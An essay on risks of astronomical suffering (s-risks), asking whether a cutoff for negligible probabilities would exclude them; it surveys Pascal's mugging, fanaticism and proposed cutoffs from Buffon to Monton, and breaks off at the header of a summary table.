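# Would a cutoff for tiny probabilities exclude risks of astronomical suffering?

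## Astronomical suffering, expected value and the idea of a probability cutoff

A risk of astronomical suffering, or s-risk, is a risk that the future will contain suffering on a scale far beyond everything that people and animals have endured on Earth. Proposed examples include a tyranny that spreads through space and never ends, and enormous numbers of computer minds that suffer. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours estimates in *S-risks* that fewer than 50 people worldwide work explicitly on reducing these risks.

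Even people who take s-risks very seriously tend to call any particular one improbable. This matters because of an older debate in decision theory, the study of how to choose well under uncertainty. Some philosophers and risk analysts hold that a sensible person ignores possibilities whose probability falls below some cutoff, and their proposed cutoffs range from about one in ten thousand to far below one in a million. If they are right, s-risks might fall below the cutoff, and nobody would need to give them any weight, however terrible they would be.

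### What counts as astronomical suffering

Writers use "s-risk" in three senses, and how likely an s-risk is depends a good deal on which sense is meant. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* uses a definition from a 2016 essay by Althaus and Gloor, in which s-risks are risks of events that bring about suffering "in cosmically significant amounts". *S-risk FAQ* (Baumann, 2017) explains that "significant" here means significant relative to expected future suffering. An event that added a billion miserable lives would be appalling by any historical standard, yet it might not qualify if the future was already expected to contain many trillions of them.

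Daniel (2017), in the introductory talk *S-risks*, starts from the same wording but then sets a fixed threshold. The suffering must be severe, and there must be vastly more of it than Earth has seen in its whole history. People kill about 70 billion land animals a year for meat, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk, and many of them live in very bad conditions. But Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, does not count animal farming as an s-risk that has already come true, because the suffering would have to exceed the present amount by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

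People who talk about s-risks often mean only outcomes worse than human extinction, though. The two meanings can differ in a case Daniel describes, a universe one quarter full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness. It contains vastly more suffering than Earth has ever seen. Someone who thinks the happiness outweighs the suffering would still prefer it to an empty universe, but someone who gives strong priority to relieving suffering might not. So whether an outcome is worse than extinction depends on a person's values as well as on what happens.

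The probability of an s-risk depends on which definition is used. 80,000 Hours thinks it very likely that the future will hold at least some suffering, and possible that it will hold vastly more than Earth has so far. It guesses that outcomes worse than extinction are very unlikely, and much less likely than extinction itself. Even the Center on Long-Term Risk, which exists to reduce s-risks, also says that the worst of them seem much less likely than human extinction. The term "s-risk" alone is best kept for Daniel's sense, suffering far beyond Earth's past, and "s-risk worse than extinction" for the narrower group.

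Baumann also sorts s-risks by how they might come about. His three kinds are incidental, agential and natural:

- An incidental s-risk is a by-product of some other aim. An advanced AI system might run huge numbers of simulated minds in order to learn about human psychology, and those minds might be able to suffer.
- An agential s-risk comes from someone who wants to do harm. A dictator with far more powerful technology than any today might use it to torment a hated group without end.
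- A natural s-risk needs no agent at all. Hunger, disease and predation, which wild animals suffer on Earth, might be common on many planets.

If humans carried wildlife to other planets, Baumann would class the resulting suffering as incidental, because it would result from a human project. He worries least about natural s-risks, because nobody has observed life elsewhere and he sees little reason to expect a new natural source of suffering on that scale. The example of simulated minds assumes that something other than a biological animal can suffer. Daniel reports that most current views in the philosophy of mind allow this in principle, but the Center on Long-Term Risk calls the matter philosophically controversial. Baumann offers all his scenarios as informed guesses and adds that they may cover only a small fraction of the possible s-risks.

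### Credence and expected value

An insurer can estimate the probability of a house fire by counting past fires, but nobody can count past cosmic catastrophes. A probability for an s-risk therefore has to be a credence, which is a person's degree of belief in a claim, from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.001 in an s-risk finds it about as likely as drawing one particular ticket from a box of a thousand. Credences can be badly wrong. Daniel cites psychological research suggesting that people judge an event's probability by how easily they can recall an example, and he infers that they underestimate unprecedented events. That is a fair reason to distrust a snap judgment that an s-risk is absurd, but it doesn't show how much higher the credence should be.

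The usual way to combine a credence with the size of the stakes is to calculate expected value, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose that a town can afford only one of two projects. A clinic would certainly prevent 100 cases of severe illness. A new water filter would protect against a contamination that has a 1 per cent chance of happening and would otherwise make 50,000 people severely ill. The filter prevents 0.01 × 50,000 = 500 cases in expectation, so a town that maximises expected value buys the filter, even though there is a 99 per cent chance that it will make no difference.

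Few people object to that. If the probability shrinks to one in a billion, the filter prevents only 0.00005 cases in expectation with 50,000 people at stake, and the clinic has a much higher expected value. But if more than 100 billion people are at stake, the filter has the higher expected value again. In general, if the certain good is worth *v* and the probability of disaster is *p*, averting the disaster has the higher expected value whenever its size is greater than *v*/*p*. So for any *p* above zero, a large enough disaster outweighs the certain good.

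This arithmetic has no practical bearing on a town's water supply, since no town has 100 billion people, but it matters for s-risks. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects that the universe may come to hold far more sentient beings than now live on Earth, through space settlement or digital minds. If, for illustration, an s-risk had 10^20 victims (a one followed by twenty zeros), a one in 10^18 chance of averting their suffering would have the same expected value as averting the suffering of 100 victims for certain, and any larger chance would be worth more. With stakes this large, a person who reasons this way hardly needs to ask how likely the disaster is.

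Daniel himself rejects the argument that because s-risks are the worst risks, preventing them is the best thing to do. He says it also matters how likely a risk is, how easily people could reduce it, and how many are already trying. If s-risks had probability zero, working on them would make no sense.

### Fanaticism

Philosophers call this troubling feature of the arithmetic "fanaticism". Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, defines it as the claim that for any probability ε, however tiny, and any finite value *v*, there is some larger finite value *V* such that a gamble that yields *V* with probability ε, and nothing otherwise, is better than getting *v* for certain. In the version for harms, which covers s-risks, a tiny risk of a large enough harm is worse than any given harm that is sure to happen. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, asks whether one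 should be willing to give up any finite amount for a tiny chance of a vast gain, or to escape a tiny chance of a vast loss.

Wilkinson's main example, Dyson's Wager, shows how strange the claim can look. A donor has $2,000. One charity distributes bednets against malaria and would certainly prevent one death with the donation. The other does speculative research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that will be common in the far future, and there is a tiny chance that the donation would lead to infinitely many blissful lives. Wilkinson sets this chance at one in 10^100. A donor who maximises expected value, and who thinks total value grows without limit as good lives are added, must fund the research even if the bednets would save a billion people.

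Wilkinson admits that this strongly conflicts with his own intuition, but he doubts that intuition deserves much trust in such cases. In the studies he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on a fingerprint match when the false-positive rate was one in a hundred as when it was one in a million, and many respondents judged an operation with a 1 per cent chance of permanent harm to be no worse than a risk-free one. These findings show that people reason poorly about small probabilities. They weaken the case against fanaticism but give no further reason to accept the bet on positronium, and Wilkinson goes on to base his defence on other arguments, about the unwelcome consequences of denying fanaticism.

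Someone can avoid fanaticism and still rank options by multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability and adding the results, provided that utility has an upper limit. According to Wilkinson, many economists do this. They maximise expected utility, where utility rises with the value of an outcome but levels off, so that beyond some point even an enormous improvement adds almost nothing. An option with a tiny probability of success then can't become the best one just because the stakes grow.

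### Ignoring what is too unlikely

A person who applies a cutoff picks a small number, treats every probability below it as zero, and maximises expected value over what remains. Philosophers call this probability discounting, and risk analysts call the cutoff a *de minimis* threshold. Wilkinson traces the proposal to d'Alembert and Buffon in the eighteenth century, and names the philosophers Nick Smith and Bradley Monton as recent proponents.

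Suppose the town adopts a cutoff of one in a million. It then ignores the one-in-a-billion chance of contamination and builds the clinic, whether the disaster would strike 50,000 people or 10^20. Under such a cutoff, the donor in Dyson's Wager buys bednets.

However, a cutoff does not change the weight of risks above it. A disaster with a probability of one in a thousand and 10^20 victims still has an expected toll of 10^17 victims, which outweighs every ordinary concern. A person who uses a cutoff therefore gives an s-risk either no weight or almost all the weight, and a modest difference in a probability that nobody can measure well may determine which. This is why the exact place of the cutoff matters much more for s-risks than for house fires.

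*Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* (Kosonen, 2023) considers cutoffs as a reply to longtermism, the view that how the far future goes is what matters most morally. If the case for longtermism depends on tiny probabilities of vast value, setting those probabilities to zero might defeat it. Kosonen argues that it does not. S-risks pose a narrower version of this problem that is harder in one respect, because people concerned about s-risks focus on a particular bad kind of future, which may be much less likely than a long future of any kind.

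### Improbable or negligible

It is natural to suspect that concern about s-risks depends on multiplying tiny probabilities by huge stakes. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates the general worry with a 10^-20 chance of 10^40, which has the same expected value as a certain 10^20, though treating the two as equivalent in a decision is counter-intuitive. People who share the worry often compare such reasoning to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger's absurd promise is accepted because its stakes are large enough to outweigh its improbability. Daniel and Baumann both reply to this objection as applied to s-risks, though neither names a critic who has made it.

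Daniel replies, "This is not Pascal's wager!" Blaise Pascal argued that it is not worth risking hell, however unlikely one thinks it is that God exists. Daniel objects that Pascal's argument relies on one arbitrarily chosen set of ancient books, which gives no reason to think one kind of hell more probable than its rivals. Worries about s-risks, he says, draw on scientific theories and general knowledge of the world, and assume no technology beyond what people who worry about AI already consider. He concludes that s-risks are not much less likely than extinction caused by AI. Someone could accept this defence of the evidence and still think the resulting probability too small to bother with. The comparison with extinction is also of little use to a reader who gives AI-caused extinction a negligible probability.

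*Non-Negligible*, from the Center for Reducing Suffering, grants that ignoring extremely small probabilities may be a sane response to Pascal's mugging and that any particular cutoff feels somewhat arbitrary, but argues that s-risks lie above a reasonable one. Its main reason is that s-risks are disjunctive, meaning that they could arise in many separate ways, so the chance of at least one is higher than the chance of any given one. It adds that the causes are familiar (cruelty, indifference, nature), that technology keeps opening new ways to cause harm, and that the future population could be so large that a disaster affecting only a tiny fraction of it could still cause astronomical suffering.

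The point about population is a good one if an s-risk means far more suffering than Earth has seen so far. It is much weaker if the term means an outcome worse than extinction, since a future in which a tiny fraction of beings suffer may be very good on balance. The point about separate routes is sound but yields no figure, and the Center for Reducing Suffering says that nobody can calculate the precise probability. 80,000 Hours finds it plausible that the risks are too low to focus on, since there may be strong incentives to prevent them and agents in general seem to seek happiness and avoid suffering. Daniel answers part of this by arguing that vast suffering needs no evil intent and can come about by accident or in a conflict, as it has in wars and on factory farms.

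Asking whether s-risks are "improbable" therefore can't settle the disagreement. Some writers hold a credence of one in a thousand, which is low by everyday standards but well above most proposed cutoffs. The same writers might give a far smaller number to an outcome worse than extinction. The result also depends on which event's probability is compared with the cutoff. Suppose there are twenty independent routes to an s-risk, each with a probability of one in 200,000. Someone who applies a cutoff of one in 100,000 to each route will discard all twenty, although the chance that at least one of them happens is about one in 10,000. Or suppose an s-risk has a probability of one in a thousand, and one researcher's career would lower it by a millionth of that amount. The probability of the catastrophe is well above a cutoff of one in a million, but the researcher's chance of preventing it, one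 in a billion, is far below. Dyson's Wager is similar to the second example, because its tiny probability is the chance that one donor's $2,000 makes the difference.

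## How small the probabilities are in Pascal's mugging

Pascal's mugging has two main versions, and only the later one puts a number on the probability. Yudkowsky (2007) described and named the problem in a blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*. Bostrom (2009) rewrote it as a dialogue for a philosophy journal in *Pascal's mugging*.

### Yudkowsky's threat

A stranger says that unless he gets five dollars, he will use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. He claims that our world is a computer simulation and that he can reach the machinery that runs it.

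The number is written in Knuth's up-arrow notation, a compact way to write enormous numbers. 3^3 is 27, and 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3^^^3 is a tower of about 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below. That is already far larger than the number of atoms in the known universe, around 10^80, and 3^^^^3 is vastly larger again.

Yudkowsky doesn't give a probability for the stranger's story, but he relies on a formal version of Occam's razor, under which a hypothesis that takes *n* bits to write as a computer program starts with a probability of 2^-*n*. Every 20 extra bits make a hypothesis about a million times less likely. The stranger's story takes many more bits than its few English words suggest, so its probability is minute. But a very short program can generate 3^^^^3, so threatening that many people adds very few bits, and the stakes grow far faster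 than the probability shrinks.

Yudkowsky shows how little the exact probability matters by imagining a decimal point followed by as many zeros as the Bible is long, and then a 1. That is one in 10 to the power of several million, yet multiplying it by 3^^^^3 still gives roughly 3^^^^3. He doesn't claim that this is the right probability, and says he would sooner doubt his own grasp of rationality than pay. He worried that an AI built to follow the rule literally would pay.

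### Bostrom's offer

In Bostrom's story, a mugger who has forgotten his gun makes Pascal an offer instead of a threat. Pascal has 10 livres (old French money) in his wallet, and the mugger promises to bring back more tomorrow if Pascal hands it over. Pascal guesses there is a one in 1,000 chance that the mugger will keep his promise. The mugger then offers 2,000 times the money. Pascal refuses, because he thinks the man is much less likely to bring him 20,000 livres than 100.

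The mugger then claims to come from the Seventh Dimension and to have magic that can produce any finite amount of happiness. Pascal thinks the probability that the mugger has such powers is one in a quadrillion (10^15). He thinks the probability that the mugger has them and would also keep any promise he made is one in 10 quadrillion (10^16), which is about the chance of a fair coin landing heads 53 times in a row.

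Pascal values his 10 livres at one happy day. He also thinks that twice as many happy days are always twice as good, without limit. If the mugger promises 10 quadrillion extra happy days, the expected gain is 10^-16 × 10^16 = 1 day, which is just what the wallet is worth. So the mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion days (10^18), and the sum becomes

10^-16 × 10^18 − 1 = 99.

Pascal hands over his wallet because the trade has an expected surplus of 99 happy days. Every quantity in the calculation is finite, so the result doesn't depend on the paradoxes of infinity that affect Pascal's original wager.

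Yudkowsky (2013), in *Pascal's Muggle*, thinks these numbers are too small to cause the problem he had in mind. He would put the chance of a random person being a "Matrix Lord" below one in 10^18, and at that credence the offer from Bostrom's mugger isn't worth accepting. This is an upper limit on the probability of one part of the story, and he gives no lower limit. By his account, if the story takes a little over 332 bits to describe, the penalty for its complexity is enough to outweigh a promise to save 10^100 lives, since 2^-332 is about 10^-100. Only a far larger promise, such as 10^(10^100) lives, would outweigh the penalty.

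### Why the mugger wins

Both muggers depend on three things that are easily confused. One is an extremely small probability. That alone is not troubling, since a lottery ticket also has a tiny chance of winning and people can fairly easily work out whether it is worth its price.

The mugger can also raise the stakes whenever he likes, since he only has to make a bigger promise. If Pascal had put the probability at one in 10^19 instead of one in 10^16, the final offer would have been a bad one, but the mugger could have raised it. So it hardly matters that Pascal made his number up on the spot.

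The last is that the mugger's word is the only evidence for the Seventh Dimension. If physicists had already found signs of it, paying might still be unwise, but it would look much less absurd.

### A probability that falls as the promise rises

When the mugger offers money, Pascal's credence drops as the sum goes up, but he assigns the same credence to any magical promise, so a large enough one persuades him to hand over his wallet. Some people therefore propose that the probability should fall at least as fast as the promised payoff rises. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* entry describes a version in which the chance that someone has the power to affect 10^*n* people is roughly one in 10^*n*.

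The same idea applies to Bostrom's happy days. Pascal gives a probability of one in 10^16 to a promise of 10^16 days, so the offer is worth one day in expectation. If the mugger promises a hundred times as much, Pascal's credence falls by a factor of a hundred, and the offer is still worth 10^-18 × 10^18 = 1 day. The same is true at 10^30 days. But if his credence fell only tenfold for each hundredfold rise, the promise of 10^18 days would be worth ten days, and the mugger could raise the offer's value without limit by promising more.

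*Pascal's Muggle* credits Robin Hanson with the rationale for lowering the probability as the number of people at stake grows. Hardly anyone can be solely responsible for the fate of a vast number of people. If one person can decide the fate of a trillion others, the chance that a randomly chosen individual is that person is around one in a trillion. This reason for the falling probability doesn't depend on wanting to refuse the mugger.

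Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, continue Bostrom's dialogue by having Pascal assign lower probabilities to larger promises. He gives *x* days of bliss a probability of 1 in 10^6 × (*x* + 1,000). One day then gets about one in a billion, and no promise, however large, has an expected value of even a millionth of a day, which is less than a tenth of a second. The mugger replies that whenever he promises *x* days, 2^*x* silent colleagues are promising the same, so the total expected value grows without limit as *x* increases. Pascal can choose a function that falls faster, but the mugger complains that Pascal is picking whatever function gives the answer he wants. Hiller and Hasan accept that this looks ad hoc.

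Yudkowsky raises a different difficulty, that a probability can be so low that no evidence would overcome it. He imagines a mugger who promises to save 10^(10^100) lives and tears open the sky to prove his powers. Someone who began with a probability of one in 10^(10^100) must still refuse to believe him, because no human could take in enough evidence. The same person would have to reject a well-confirmed theory of physics if it implied that our descendants could be that numerous.

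Yudkowsky then finds a partial way out. Suppose that the mugger offers to save *N* lives, and that the torn sky is a billion times more likely if he is honest than if he is lying. The credence that he is honest rises from one in *N* to a billion in *N*, so paying him saves a billion lives in expectation. That figure depends on the strength of the evidence, not on the size of the promise. Yudkowsky finds this "a bit suspicious" but knows of nothing better.

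### Many muggers

Hiller and Hasan prefer a reply that leaves expected value theory unchanged. It resembles an old objection to Pascal's wager, that there are many possible gods and some may punish the belief that others reward. In their dialogue, a stranger suggests that one of the mugger's friends might give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss because he refused to pay. Pascal finds this no less likely than the mugger keeping his promise. For each huge reward that might follow from paying, an equally likely reward of the same size might follow from refusing, so the two cancel, but the mugger had led Pascal to consider only the rewards for paying.

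Someone might object that the mugger has at least made Pascal a promise, while nobody has promised him anything about the friends. Hiller and Hasan answer that a being with such powers would hardly need a wallet. The mugger's request for one is therefore evidence that he lacks those powers.

The weak point is the word "equally". Suppose that the mugger's story is more likely than its opposite by only one part in a million. At Pascal's credence, the difference is one in 10^22. The expected gain is then a ten-thousandth of a day if the mugger offers 10^18 days, but a hundred million days if he offers 10^30. Yudkowsky made this objection in both posts. The mugger in a later dialogue, Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), makes it too, insisting that the smallest difference in probability is enough to favour one act over another. Hiller and Hasan reply that one side may in some objective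 sense be likelier, but that Pascal has no reason to say which. Their argument succeeds if having no reason to favour either side entitles a person to treat the two as exactly equally likely. Someone who thinks the lack of a reason shows only that the balance is unknown will still feel drawn to the mugger's offer.

Tiny probabilities don't always cancel out. An unnecessary car trip is slightly more likely to make the climate worse than better, so its small risk still counts. Or suppose the mugger may be about to knock Pascal out. If Pascal divides the next few seconds into quadrillionths, the chance of a blow in any one of them is tiny, but stepping back lowers the chance in all of them, so he should step back.

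### How s-risks compare

A credence of one in a thousand, which some writers give to an s-risk, is ten trillion times the credence Pascal gives the mugger's story. Someone who thought an s-risk a million times less likely than that would still find it ten million times more likely than the mugger's story. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* notes that people routinely insure against, or try to prevent, risks of about one in a million. However, the chance that one person's act determines whether an s-risk happens may be far smaller than the chance of the s-risk itself. Thornley (2026) makes this point about AI catastrophes in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*.

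The evidence for s-risks is also of a different kind. The Center for Reducing Suffering calls their causes familiar on the basis of history. Tyrants and terrorists have caused vast harm on purpose, and factory farming and much of the brutality of war come from expedience and indifference. Such harm can also grow quickly. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, the number of land animals killed for meat each year rose about sevenfold between 1970 and 2020.

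Sanjay (2022), in *Does this solve Pascal's Muggings?*, imagines an s-risk supported only by his claim that goblins will appear at the winter solstice of 2027. Anyone could just as easily invent goblins who do the reverse. An equal and opposite counterpart to the record of factory farming is much harder to find, because that record doesn't depend on the word of someone asking for money.

That record shows that people will let billions of animals suffer when it is cheap and convenient. It doesn't show that humans will settle space or build minds that can suffer, and without something like that the suffering can't become astronomical. It also doesn't show which acts would help. The Center on Long-Term Risk admits that unpredictable factors might turn a good influence into a bad one, and it looks for conditions that would last a very long time once they set in, because then people need to foresee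 only the nearer future. If an act seemed exactly as likely to cause an s-risk as to prevent one, Hiller and Hasan's reply would apply after all. They suspect that some of the remote risks to future people that Balfour describes do cancel in this way.

The sceptic can also point to the stakes in Balfour's version of the mugging, where the mugger claims no magical powers. He sits in a pub and shows Pascal's descendant published estimates that ten quadrillion people could live on Earth in the future. He then says that a plague is coming, that a brewery is also making the vaccine, and that the price of one pint will keep the brewery's electricity on. Pascal's descendant assigns a probability of one in a billion to the plague and, if it is real, one in a million to the pint making the difference. The combined probability is one in a quadrillion, so buying the pint saves ten lives in expectation.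 If the estimates also include digital minds or other galaxies, buying the pint saves millions of lives in expectation, even though the evidence about the brewery is the same.

Advocates of work on s-risks can make the same move, since the Center for Reducing Suffering says that the stakes grow with the future population. The earlier example was a one in a thousand chance of 10^20 victims. A scenario with 10^30 victims that is ten thousand times less likely has an expected toll a million times higher. It dominates the calculation even though factory farming and war are no more evidence for it than for the smaller one. The forum post *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* objects to this style of reasoning in general. It gives the example of a one in a sextillion (10^21) chance of helping septillions (10^24) of future beings, and doubts that people can think usefully about such probabilities at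 all.

S-risks happen in a physical universe, which limits how large the stakes can be. Yudkowsky argues that stakes no larger than the known universe don't produce the problem he meant by Pascal's mugging, even if having a larger impact is given a lower prior probability. By his rough calculation, the 100 billion or so humans who have ever lived might decide the fate of about 10^80 centuries of future life, and the prior probability of being among them is around one in 10^68. But he thinks ordinary experience of life on Earth is strong enough evidence to overcome that low prior. He had in mind charities that try to prevent human extinction, and he takes the apparent size of the future at face value. A sceptic can reject his calculation by doubting that size, but would need a reason other than the size itself.

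## The cutoffs that have been proposed

The idea of a cutoff grew out of a gambling puzzle, the St. Petersburg game. A player flips a fair coin until it lands heads, and wins $2 if that takes one flip, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three, and so on. The chance of each result halves as the prize doubles, so every result adds the same amount to the expected value:

½ × $2 + ¼ × $4 + ⅛ × $8 + … = $1 + $1 + $1 + …

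The sum has no limit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, a person who maximises expected value should therefore pay any finite price to play, despite a three in four chance of winning $4 or less. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who posed the original problem in 1713, thought the long runs should not count. Wikipedia's *Nicolausian discounting* quotes his 1714 remark that very improbable cases "must be neglected and assumed to be zero".

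Anyone who favors ignoring tiny probabilities has to say how small a probability must be to ignore. The proposed cutoffs range from one in a hundred to one in 10^50, and not all of them are answers to the same question.

### Figures near one in a thousand

The largest proposed cutoffs come from law. James Bernoulli, Nicolaus's uncle, wrote about "moral certainty", a probability so close to 1 that people cannot perceive the difference. He wanted the authorities to fix a number for it so that a judge could not favour one side. Neugebauer, in *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox*, quotes the two examples Bernoulli gave in 1713, 99/100 and 999/1000, though Bernoulli argued for neither. A court using them would ignore a doubt of one in a hundred or one in a thousand.

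To find out which probabilities people ignore in practice, Neugebauer also asked participants what they would pay for versions of the St. Petersburg game that end after a set number of flips. Their offers stopped rising once the game allowed more than six tails in a row, and he infers that they neglected every prize with a probability of 1/64 or less. This shows how people price a game for small sums, but it is not much of a guide to what they should ignore, since it would be rash to ignore a 1 in 64 chance of a serious accident.

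A modern proposal near one in a thousand comes from a commenter in an online discussion about whether to keep working on AI safety at very poor odds. The commenter would penalise long shots, starting in personal matters with events so rare that a person expects to see fewer than one in a lifetime. In altruistic matters, the penalty would start with events expected fewer than once in the history of humanity, which the commenter guessed was around one in a thousand for something on the scale of AI safety. The penalty applies to the chance that the work succeeds, not to the chance of the catastrophe, which the people in that discussion thought very high.

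The philosophers Jeff Sebo and Robert Long use the same number for a different question. In a 2023 paper, they argue that people owe some moral consideration to any being, including an AI system, that has a non-negligible chance of being sentient (able to feel), and they count one in a thousand as non-negligible. They do not claim that smaller chances may be ignored. Their probability is a degree of confidence that a being is sentient, while a cutoff for s-risks would apply to the chance of a future event. A being that passes their test also gains only some weight alongside everyone else's interests, whereas an s-risk that passes a cutoff may outweigh everything else.

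### Buffon and the fear of death

The French naturalist Buffon looked for a probability that people ignore even when they care enormously about the event. He chose death as the event because he thought people fear nothing more. His mortality tables gave odds of 10,189 to 1 that a 56-year-old man would survive the next 24 hours. A healthy man of that age has mature judgment and plenty of experience, and he does not worry about dying that day. Buffon concluded that every hope or fear with a probability no greater than that of the man's death should count as zero, and he rounded the figure to 1 in 10,000 (Buffon 1777, translated in Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca 2010, *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon's 'Essays on Moral Arithmetic'*).

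Daniel Bernoulli, Nicolaus's cousin, approved of the method but not the number. In a letter of 1762 he pointed out that the tables include people who are already ill, while the men who feel no fear are healthy, so he thought the cutoff should be closer to 1 in 100,000. Buffon admitted that a healthy man's risk is a little lower than the tables suggest, but he saw no need to lower the cutoff that far and added that the change would not affect his main conclusions.

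The marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician of the same period, also started from death but looked at a difference between two risks. He put the chance of dying from a sudden illness in a given week at 1 in 30,160 for a man of 37 and 1 in 24,960 for a man of 47. Since the older man seems no more worried than the younger one, Condorcet took the gap between the two to be negligible:

1/24,960 − 1/30,160 = 1/144,768.

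Arguments of this kind depend on people being right not to worry. The historian Gibbon, in *Memoirs of My Life and Writings*, accepted Buffon's observation but thought that "our courage is the effect of thoughtlessness, rather than of reflection". He asked whether anyone would feel easy about a public lottery to choose someone for immediate death if their own name were on one of the 10,000 tickets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly objects that Buffon moves from what people do ignore to what they ought to ignore, which requires the further premise that everyday reactions to risk are always rational.

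Buffon saw part of the difficulty and said that his measure applied to the reasons behind hopes and fears, not to the feelings themselves. But his only evidence of what is reasonable is that 56-year-olds are calm about their risk of death. He also considered a man who receives a large deposit from a friend and records it in writing the same day, as if he might die overnight. Buffon attributed this to honesty and consideration for the friend, and said that people often do more for others than for themselves. This reply is weak, because sudden death is one of the main things the record guards against. It also limits his test, because if people are more careful on behalf of others, the risk of death that a man ignores for himself is a poor measure of the risks to others that he may ignore, and nearly all the victims of an s-risk would be other people.

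Buffon's method also gives different cutoffs in different centuries. A commenter on Kaj Sotala's forum post *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* put the chance of dying within the next 24 hours at about 30 in a million, or one in 33,000. That would make the cutoff less than a third of Buffon's. Better medicine would therefore lower the cutoff, which is a strange reason to start considering a war that was previously too improbable to count.

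### One in a million

Regulators' one-in-a-million cutoff comes from cancer regulation, where it refers to one person's added chance of cancer over a lifetime. In 1961 the statisticians Nathan Mantel and W. Ray Bryan suggested that an added risk of one in 100 million could count as virtual safety. The US Food and Drug Administration proposed that figure in 1973 for traces of carcinogenic animal drugs in meat. It relaxed the figure to one in a million in 1977 because it had come to think the stricter level was too limiting for the health benefit it brought.

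Regulators who accept such a risk know roughly how much harm to expect. If 200 million people each run a one in a million risk, about 200 will fall ill. An s-risk with the same probability would almost certainly never happen, but if it did, it would harm an enormous number of victims at once. Accepting the first kind of risk is therefore a doubtful precedent for accepting the second.

In a popular book of the 1940s, the French mathematician Émile Borel argued that the cutoff for negligible probabilities depends on the scale, whatever the hazard. He thought an individual could ignore a chance of one in a million, since people in a large city accept about that much risk of a fatal accident each day. His cutoff was one in 10^15 for the whole population of the Earth and one in 10^50 for the cosmos. The cutoffs are lower at larger scales because an event with more chances to happen must be less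 likely on each occasion before people can be sure that it won't. Neugebauer mentions Borel's best-known example of something too improbable to occur, a monkey that produces a given long text by hitting typewriter keys at random.

In *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, Gregory Lewis also uses one in a million, but as a level above which people should not dismiss a risk. He gives three main examples of people guarding against risks around that size.

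The first is engine failure. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours. He converts this to a chance of between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 for a typical flight. He puts the chance of a fatal crash from engine failure below one in a million flights, and the latest cases he found were in the 1990s. Airlines still fly planes that can land on the remaining engine, and pilots practise engine failures in simulators and plan for one before take-off. People admire a pilot's diligence even though it may lower the chance of a crash by only a few millionths or billionths.

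His second example is voting. In one early model, the chance that a single vote decides an election is *k*/*n*, where *n* is the number of voters and *k* lies between 1 and 10 depending on how close the race is. With more than 10 million voters, the chance is below one in a million. Some people still think voting is rational, because a decisive vote for a better government would benefit the whole population. A strict cutoff of one in a million would rule out that reasoning.

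Lewis's last main example is asteroids. He puts the chance of a collision with a "planet killer" at between one in a million and one in ten million per century, and thinks most people are glad that astronomers are watching for one.

Lewis and Buffon both appeal to what sensible people do but reach very different conclusions, partly because people respond to more than probability. A healthy man can do little about his chance of dying today, whereas a second engine does reduce the risk of a crash. Repetition matters too. Airlines operate millions of flights a year, so guarding against a one-in-a-million risk per flight means guarding against several expected crashes a year. Asteroids are a closer parallel to s-risks, because the losses can't average out over many planets. They are also a less secure example, because Lewis allows that planetary defence may not be the best use of its practitioners'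 time, though he says much the same about airline safety and political engagement. He insists only that people should decide this by weighing costs and benefits in the ordinary way, not by applying a rule that excludes the risk in advance.

Lewis calls his threshold of one in a million very conservative, and he doesn't claim that risks below it don't matter. He considers one in 10^10 "reasonably pascalian", meaning that it resembles Pascal's mugging. He says that something different may be appropriate at one in 10^60, but leaves open where the boundary lies.

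### One in a billion and below

Tarsney has suggested a cutoff that is, in practice, around one in a billion. It comes from stochastic dominance, a rule most decision theorists accept, which requires preferring one gamble to another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching each level of value and a better chance of reaching some level. People are very unsure how much good or bad the world will contain whatever they do. When that uncertainty is added to both options, a long shot with a higher expected value may dominate the safe option, and the rule then requires choosing it. If the long shot's probability of success is too small, it does not dominate, and a person may ignore it but doesn't have to. The cutoff depends on how wide the uncertainty is compared with the value of the safe option.

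Sotala ties the cutoff to the number of chances a person gets. If a bet pays a dollar one time in ten, it makes sense to value it at ten cents because someone who takes many such bets ends up with about ten cents per bet. That reason fails when the probability is so low that the bet will never pay off. He imagines a person who accepts one of the mugger's offers every second for 60 years, about 1.9 billion offers, each with a probability of one in 10^21. The chance that none ever pays is 0.999999999998. His first rule is therefore to ignore a probability *p* if

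(number of such deals in a lifetime) × *p* < 1.

For the person in the example, the cutoff is about one in 1.9 billion. Sotala himself thinks 1 is probably too high for the right-hand side, because most people would then have no reason to wear seat belts.

A commenter on the same post suggests one in ten billion, reasoning that with about ten billion people alive, at least one must be having experiences wholly disconnected from reality, and nobody can rule out being that person. The commenter concludes that nobody has much reason to worry about anything less likely than that. Another commenter objects that planning for undetectable insanity is pointless because people could not tell which choices would be good, and that this would be true even if such insanity were much more likely.

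Bradley Monton's cutoff may be the smallest that a contemporary philosopher has defended at length. *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (Monton 2019) argues from the St. Petersburg game and Pascal's mugging that people who maximise expected utility will, in some situations, very probably end up poor and close to death for nothing. Monton instead proposes probability discounting, which means ignoring sufficiently small probabilities whatever the stakes. His own cutoff is reportedly about one in 2 quadrillion (2 × 10^15), close to the chance of 51 heads in a row, and he regards the choice as "subjective within reason". This is only just large enough to exclude the threat in Bostrom's version of Pascal's mugging. Pascal's credence in the mugger's story is one in 10 quadrillion, a fifth of the cutoff. Had he thought the story ten times likelier, he would have had to hand over his wallet.

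| Cutoff | Proposer | What the probability is of | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
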